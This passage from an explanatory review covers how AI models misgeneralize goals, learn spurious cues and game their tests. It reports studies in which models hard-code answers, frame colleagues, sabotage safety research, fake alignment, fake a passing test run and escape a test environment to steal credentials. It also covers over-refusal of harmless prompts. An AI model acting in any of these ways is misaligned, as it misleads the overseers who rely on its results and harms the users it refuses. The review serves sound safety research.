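$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is how plausible each candidate was beforehand. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is nevertheless the larger of the two. On a small grid, paths to the square where the goal used to be were millions of times more likely under the first explanation. For paths that mostly wandered, the second explanation was ahead by about 14 to 1. The researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the exercise checks the definition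 but doesn't test a trained agent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Even when an agent clearly has a goal, it can be hard to tell what it is. The coin agents might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The system also contains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The acting part had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, so neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

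An agent can also keep pursuing a step after it stops being useful. In a maze with keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

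In all these games the reward was correct, but the agents scored badly on it once conditions changed. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. But a correct reward can still be consistent with more than one goal. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favored shape over color, so this is a failure only if the designers wanted lines.

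### One goal after another

Developers train current AI systems in several stages, and a later stage may reward something different from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that moved through small mazes toward an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. The researchers then tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

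Each agent chose between objects fairly consistently, even though nothing in training determined how it should choose. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, based on three-quarters of the pairs. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so which feature matters more probably depends on the objects.

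Agents also still favored features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't include them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature became much less attractive than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the values until the current goal is worth a target amount $V$. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn. If $w$ holds the current values and $\phi$ marks the goal's features with 1s, training changes the values to

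$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{V-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

which divides the shortfall equally among the goal's features. Suppose the target is 4 and all values start at 0.

| | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Worth of a red cross** | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Worth of a red ring** | 2 | 4 | 4 |

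In the middle column, the agent has just finished training on red rings, but a red cross is still worth more to it. With these numbers, the model predicts that the agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time. Red already supplied half of the target when the second stage began, so "ring" needed to gain only a little.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for a larger set of 298 agents, and it allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. One alternative used only the latest goal. Another left out the order of the goals and did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The researchers trained each agent once, with one kind of network in one kind of maze. They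 have good evidence that early goals persist in such agents, but the model may not apply to systems whose goals don't break down into a few features.

### Reweighting Alice and Bob

A language model learns many ways of behaving from text before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward may mainly change how often each one appears. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to show how this could go wrong.

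The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, and 375 multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with "Distribution: B". The researchers wrote answers for two invented characters, who both begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After training on all 1,500 answers, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers whichever name the model gave.

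| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering as Alice | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

To see why, treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has the weight $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training questions. The mixture's average reward is $J=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and training that increases $J$ changes each $\eta_i$ in proportion to

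$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=w_i\,(r_i-J).$$

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the current average. Suppose Alice is right on 60% of the questions with label A, while Bob refuses them all and earns nothing. With equal weights, the average is 0.3, so Alice's weight $\eta$ initially rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Bob's weight is almost zero. Questions with label B don't enter the formula, so nothing offsets this decline, even though Bob is the only policy that answers them.

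When Alice's share doubled, accuracy under label A rose but did not double, because the researchers measured accuracy using the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run that sampled outputs at random, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The model kept its ability to answer science questions. The original Gemma got 65% of them right, and when training used label B instead of label A, the result reversed and Bob took over. The pattern also held in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. In a version with 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels, training on three labels reduced accuracy under the other three to zero.

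These results depend on which policies the researchers included. No policy answered under both labels, so training could not select one that did. Suppose the mixture also included Carol, who answers every question, and all three characters started with equal weights. Alice and Carol earn the same reward under label A, so training would remove Bob and leave each of them with half the weight. The share of label B questions the model attempts would then fall from two-thirds to half, rather than to zero. If Alice started with more weight than Carol, her lead would grow, because the formula multiplies the gain by the current weight.

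In another version, the labels were years, and each of the three policies refused questions dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for those years, while accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues use this result to illustrate how developers could keep retraining a model on recent tasks without fixing its behavior on future ones. But none of the policies answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not have improved accuracy for that year.

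This artificial construction proves that training can raise accuracy on one set of questions and eliminate it on identical ones, with no loss of skill. It can't show how often ordinary training creates such mixtures of policies, because the researchers taught the model each policy by example. The coin experiment is better evidence of what training produces on its own, since its designers controlled only where the coins were.

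### A tag that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also planted a cue in an agent's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, the ability to search the web or run Python code, and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. In one version, every factual question began with a source tag containing "WEB_INDEX_742". The tag gave no information about whether a search was necessary, but it always appeared with questions where searching helped.

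They then put the tag on grade-school math problems. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. On harder problems, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. Accuracy on the grade-school problems barely changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a developer who checked only final answers would have missed the useless searches. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, caused fewer searches on these problems but lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

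Adding programming-related tags to the math problems in training did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, concluding that a cue attaches only to a tool the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. But solving nearly half of a set of hard math problems takes some competence. The results may fit better with the idea that cues attach to whatever behavior training is currently strengthening, since accuracy on math barely improved.

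The cue's meaning mattered as well. The programming tags increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points when they appeared on factual questions. The cue also had to be fairly reliable. For the formatting instruction, the increase on harder math problems was 22 points when the cue always came with factual questions and 12 points when it did so 80% of the time. At 70% and below, the increase was about 2 points or less. Each setting had only one training run of 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

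As a remedy, Yang's team penalized each unnecessary use of a tool:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward for the answer} - 0.5\times\text{number of unnecessary calls}.$$

A correct answer earns 1, and another language model judges whether each call was necessary. An unnecessary search is then worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the tagged math problems, and its accuracy on them stayed the same or improved. This remedy needs a judge that can identify when a tool is needed, but unlike the remedies for Waterbirds, it doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue. The reported tests of the reward used only math problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have looked just as good.

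### False lessons in agents' records

An agent can also learn a bad rule without any change to its weights. Many language-model agents store records of past tasks and look up similar ones when they start a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines the effects of misleading patterns in those records, with examples from a simulated household.

In tasks that involve cooling food, agents tend to visit the fridge early and also tend to succeed. Going to the fridge first therefore has a correlation of 0.62 with success across all tasks, but only 0.03 among tasks of the same type. In another example, well-designed agents explore rooms in a spiral and succeed more often, but the records don't include how good each agent was, so the spiral looks like the cause. A third pattern comes from looking up mainly short runs. A run can be short because the agent cooled the food efficiently or because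 it happened to find the food on a particular countertop. Among short runs alone, that countertop appears linked to success.

The researchers added such patterns to the memories of several agents and measured how often the agents relied on them. These are the results for the household tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Relied on pattern with a recorded cause | Relied on pattern with an unrecorded cause | Relied on pattern from selective records |
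|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved performance on ordinary tasks but also made agents much more likely to follow a false pattern. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent without memory never sees the planted records. The experiment shows that agents rely on what they find in memory, but it doesn't measure how often they would store such patterns on their own. A proposed correction subtracts what entries written in the same situation have in common, then favors entries whose relevance doesn't depend on incidental context. With AriGraph and a Llama 4 model, the correction raised accuracy on the household tasks from 71.6% to 83.2% and cut reliance on patterns with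 an unrecorded cause from 61.8% to 42.5%.

Some agents turn their records into general rules, much as F-Supplysoft turned its Swedish purchase into a rule about acquisitions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared storing rules with storing raw records on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. Agents that stored only rules succeeded on 49.0% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only raw records. The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded it afterward. Keeping the guidance instead lowered success in all four settings tested. On household tasks, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with one model but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with another.

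A mistaken rule can do lasting harm because an agent stores records of acting on it and may later derive the same rule from them, even after the original is deleted. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but the associations don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Firms can have the same problem. A firm that enters every country by buying a company has no record of how renting an office would have worked.

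Written lessons seemed to help Zollo's banks, at least those with average experience. The difference may arise because people can question a rule before others adopt it, as managers at Twist-A did. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a similar check for agents in *When Should Agents Remember?* Their system tests each proposed lesson before deciding whether to keep it, using 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose overuse and 16 that the agent can already solve. In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped on the intended tasks. On average, these failed 23% of the tests for overuse, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept.

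Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and narrowing a lesson could often preserve its benefit. The agents' method works when an agent can repeat a task with and without the lesson and a program can check the result, neither of which is possible for a firm entering a new country.

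## Coding models that learn to game their tests

The CoinRun agents lost reward through goal misgeneralization, but a coding model that cheats on its tests gains reward. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and an automatic checker runs each solution against a set of tests. Suppose the problem is to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the only test is that the list 1, 2, 4 must give 6. One solution adds up the even numbers, and another always returns 6. Both pass, but only the first returns 18 for the list 3, 8, 10.

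Returning known answers, or *hard-coding* them, is one of the simplest forms of *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the intended task.

On hard problems, training favors the hack over an honest attempt. This differs from the robot example, where the towel was only as good a guide to the correct action as the instruction. As in the mixture of Alice and Bob, a way of answering gains weight if it earns more than the average reward. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt half the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, while hard-coding always passes. The average reward is then 0.8, compared with 0.6 for honest attempts and 1 for hard-coding, so training shifts the model toward hard-coding until few honest attempts remain.

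Tests hidden from the model help tell the two rules apart. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, counted a solution as a hack if it passed the test shown in the problem but failed the hidden ones. Using hidden tests in training would also make hard-coding useless, but a model may find other hacks, such as ending the program before any test runs.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

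In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about certain hacks, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to hack cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Safety training based on human ratings only partly helped. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming.

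Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the study with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When the instructions described three hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most settings. When information about the hacks came only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

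Wider misconduct was less consistent. In one of six tests, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its program will expand if one more human manager gets caught breaking the rules. It can then invent a violation. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on documents:

| Model and run | Misconduct, average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
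|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the misconduct came from a single test, and hacking did not cause all of it. Training on the documents alone had already raised the larger model's average, and a copy of the smaller model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more prone to misconduct.

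In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems and scored its misconduct on ten measures. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but didn't rise in runs where it never learned. Training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes didn't raise misconduct, so the training alone doesn't explain the increase. But the researchers had deliberately made the tests wrong, so correct solutions failed and only a hack could earn the reward. Ordinary training tasks usually reward honest work too, which might weaken the effect.

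### A lesson about character

A model that learns to hard-code test answers can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague. The usual explanation is that language models learn from text about many kinds of people, in which cheating tends to go with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for cheating may therefore strengthen a whole character, not just the habit of cheating.

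A small calculation shows how the lesson could depend on the instructions. Suppose a model could be playing either of two characters, a trustworthy one with a probability of 99% or a ruthless one with a probability of 1%. When nobody has permitted hacking, the trustworthy character hacks on 1% of problems and the ruthless one on 90%. After a single hack, the probability that the character is ruthless becomes

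$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.01}\approx 0.48.$$

If the instructions permit hacking and both characters hack on 90% of problems, a hack no longer distinguishes them, and the probability stays at 1%. Training may strengthen whichever characters make the rewarded behavior likely, though it does not literally perform this calculation.

*Inoculation prompting* uses this idea. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained this way still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with instructions that described hacking as acceptable. Their model learned to hack, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

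Wichers's team also tested whether the method could prevent a model from learning the hack itself. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, entirely on hard-coded solutions. After training with two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, it wrote more correct solutions than before. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. The team ran similar experiments on flattery and abusive language. Across the experiments, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally gave more protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The two-character calculation predicts this, because a hack is weaker evidence of character when the instruction would make almost anyone hack.

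However, the wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on models agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Anthropic also reports that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission earlier, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would all score higher than the other five by chance only once in 126 times. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor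 guide to what it will learn from hacking. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it.

### Permission as a new cue

If every hack in training comes with permission, the model can learn to hack only when it sees the permission. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the instructions described it, and almost never once researchers removed the description. That is useful if the description never appears again, but the models have still learned to hack when they see it.

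Instructions that only resemble those used in training can also bring bad behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad conduct with inoculating instructions. The models behaved well in standard tests, but harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculating ones triggered misconduct, even when their meaning was the opposite. The effect was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, so the results may overstate the problem for production models.

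Adding good examples to the training data can also leave misalignment that an ordinary safety test would miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code that nobody had asked for. Less than 0.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned without a cue, but 22.3% were misaligned when the model was told to format its answers as code.

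Developers use inoculation prompting despite these problems. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic's risk reports on the method's use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Golechha's team found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

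### Hacks that stay narrow

A model can also learn many hacks without becoming broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Unlike the earlier researchers, they gave the models no information about the hacks. Both models discovered hacks by themselves and used some of them on new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it once replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero for misconduct on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

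Yudelson and Ivanov think that the models learned a set of specific tricks and a slight preference for using them. The models exploited tasks that resembled their training but often gave up after one attempt on others, whereas a general drive for reward should have made them look for loopholes everywhere. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation by telling a model that hacking was evil and forbidden. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, but misconduct did not increase. Under the two-character account, hacking despite the prohibition should have made misconduct spread more.

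These two models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when the researchers trained them on examples of bad conduct. The difference may come from the invented documents in earlier studies, which could have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation. It could also come from the variety of hacks, since a model that uses only one trick may learn "I am a cheater" more easily than one that needs a different trick for each task. Or the training may have been too short or too limited to software. A commenter on the study reports knowing of several unpublished, failed attempts to produce wider misconduct through reinforcement learning. If that is right, the published studies make the spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct look more common than it is.

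Models also differ in how far hacking spreads. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, training on some hacks made GPT-OSS models better at exploiting new loopholes whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models improved only when explicitly asked.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

A third possibility is that a model learns to do whatever it thinks the grader (the program or person scoring its work) will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking but need not be reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

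To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents about which of two coding styles graders reward. One copy learned that graders reward style $f$ while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards it}-\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards the alternative}.$$

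A model that follows only the other authority would have a negative gap. The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Hacking training can therefore make a model more responsive to graders even if it doesn't search for loopholes everywhere.

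Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found more serious behavior of this kind in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not earn reward, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

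The model never made unauthorized attacks before this training, but that comparison can't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. The researchers call hacking only a plausible risk factor in real incidents. Still, the results show that a model without a generally malicious character can do serious harm in pursuit of a high score, when a harmful action would raise that score.

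### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers often train models on their own answers, favoring those that stay the same when the model tries again or sees the question in another form. This *consistency training* needs few or no human labels. It reduces variance, but a model can also be consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers a question three times and then trains on the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability

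$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

An error rate of 30% falls to 22%, but one of 70% rises to 78%. Practice can strengthen an inferior method, as in a competency trap.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on open models in which they had first planted one of four faults. One fault was a false correlation in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

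Consistency training reduced this fault in half of 173 runs, as chance would. It did not remove the shortcut or reliably strengthen it. Wichers and colleagues had more success on similar data with inoculation, which meant telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false correlation. An instruction about an unrelated topic helped much less, so whoever writes the instruction needs to know what the false correlation is.

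Consistency training did entrench one fault, agreement with users' mistakes. Africa and Mani had trained models on math problems where the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, so agreeing with the user worked as well as checking the answer. Consistency training reduced this fault in only 25% of 174 runs, but it reduced reward hacking in 63% of 175 runs. The two methods that trained models to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue reduced reward hacking by about 50 percentage points on average.

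Africa and Mani argue that agreeing with users follows one stable template, while hacks vary from task to task and so tend to disappear when a model has to be consistent. But training a model on one of its own answers per question, without selecting for consistency, also reduced hacking. This did not increase agreement with mistakes, which suggests that selecting or revising the answers caused the increase. Agreement with mistakes rose by 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without training from human feedback, but hardly changed on average in the versions that had already had it. The danger is therefore greatest when developers use consistency training before correcting the tendency to agree with mistakes.

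### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

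| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If cheating on each task were independent, an agent with the lowest rate, 0.8%, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than gaming tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

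Tests that give agents more opportunities to cheat can produce different results. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so the details of training probably matter a lot. When asked about their cheating afterward, models described it as wrong less than half the time. The reported cheating rates are lower bounds because the automated system that looked for cheating could miss cases. To reduce this uncertainty, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

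Laboratories' reports suggest that the problem persists. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, so this figure can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

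Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often coding models game their tests in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These are counts of complaints, so they don't show what share of tasks is affected, and they omit cases in which users never noticed that an agent had hard-coded an answer.

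## Simple safety rules that developers train in on purpose

Developers deliberately train some simple rules into their models, unlike the habit of hard-coding test answers, which nobody wanted coding models to learn. A model that never gives detailed help with dangerous viruses, whoever asks, will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher. Its developers accept this error because a fixed rule is predictable and users can't easily argue the model out of it. They chose this bias, whereas the robot's developers did not know about theirs until they crossed the cues.

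### Firm limits and judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a public document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and cultivating good values and judgment. Anthropic mostly chose judgment. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to work without a rigid checklist, and explains its reasoning so that the model can handle situations no rule anticipated.

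Anthropic keeps a few *hard constraints* for very high stakes, such as a ban on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It grants that bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It wants Claude to keep to them even when Claude can't answer an argument for crossing one. This makes sense if people who want help with a weapon try harder than others to find a persuasive argument.

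Anthropic also worries that training in a narrow rule could change a model's behavior more broadly. Suppose Claude is trained to recommend professional help whenever someone brings up an emotional topic, even when that does the person no good. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person, and then behave that way elsewhere. Some coding models did change broadly after learning to cheat, but that is only indirect evidence about rules that make a model too cautious.

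OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. One reason for specific rules is that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and a rule "reduces variation across similar prompts". This is close to the argument for take-the-best, but that argument concerns variation in what is learned from different samples, while OpenAI means variation among one model's answers.

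OpenAI's other main reason for writing specific rules is that intelligence doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another, and if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. This would apply even to a model with excellent judgment. Other rules were needed only because models were weak. For example, OpenAI once advised models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

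In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of its detailed rules about style, much as the firms expanding abroad had cut theirs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are still defaults.

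OpenAI limits this judgment, though. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the new version is still a set of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

One of the rules Mowshowitz quotes is an example of a chosen bias. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. If the task is in fact a simulation, the extra caution wastes some effort. But a model that judges for itself will sometimes mistake a real system for a simulated one, and the damage could be far worse than the wasted effort.

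In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code to guide models from 2027 onward (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, 2026). It also bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft asked for feedback on the draft.

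Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all want a few firm limits and continued human oversight. They differ more on what a model should rely on when no rule applies. Anthropic relies most on the model's own values and its understanding of the reasons behind the rules. OpenAI relies on what the people giving instructions intend, and Microsoft's draft emphasizes human control.

A model may also learn a different rule from the one written down. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way. No one can learn from such examples which consideration should win when they conflict, just as a network could not learn to go by shape from the pictures of stars and moons.

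### Harmless requests with alarming words

A model *over-refuses* when it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found many such refusals in small open models after *defense training*, which teaches a model to resist malicious instructions. One of these models refused to help with documentation about ignoring whitespace when comparing files, apparently because of the word "ignore".

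How often a defended model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on the defense and the test. Four defended models refused between 25% and 71% of 61 harmless technical texts chosen to be difficult. A model with a defense built by Meta refused 0.2% of a broader set of 500 harmless prompts. When the researchers marked the prompts as coming from an untrusted source, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless ones, but the share of attacks it refused also rose from 68.0% to 79.6%. All these models have seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures don't indicate how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse harmless requests.

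### Agents that stopped using their tools

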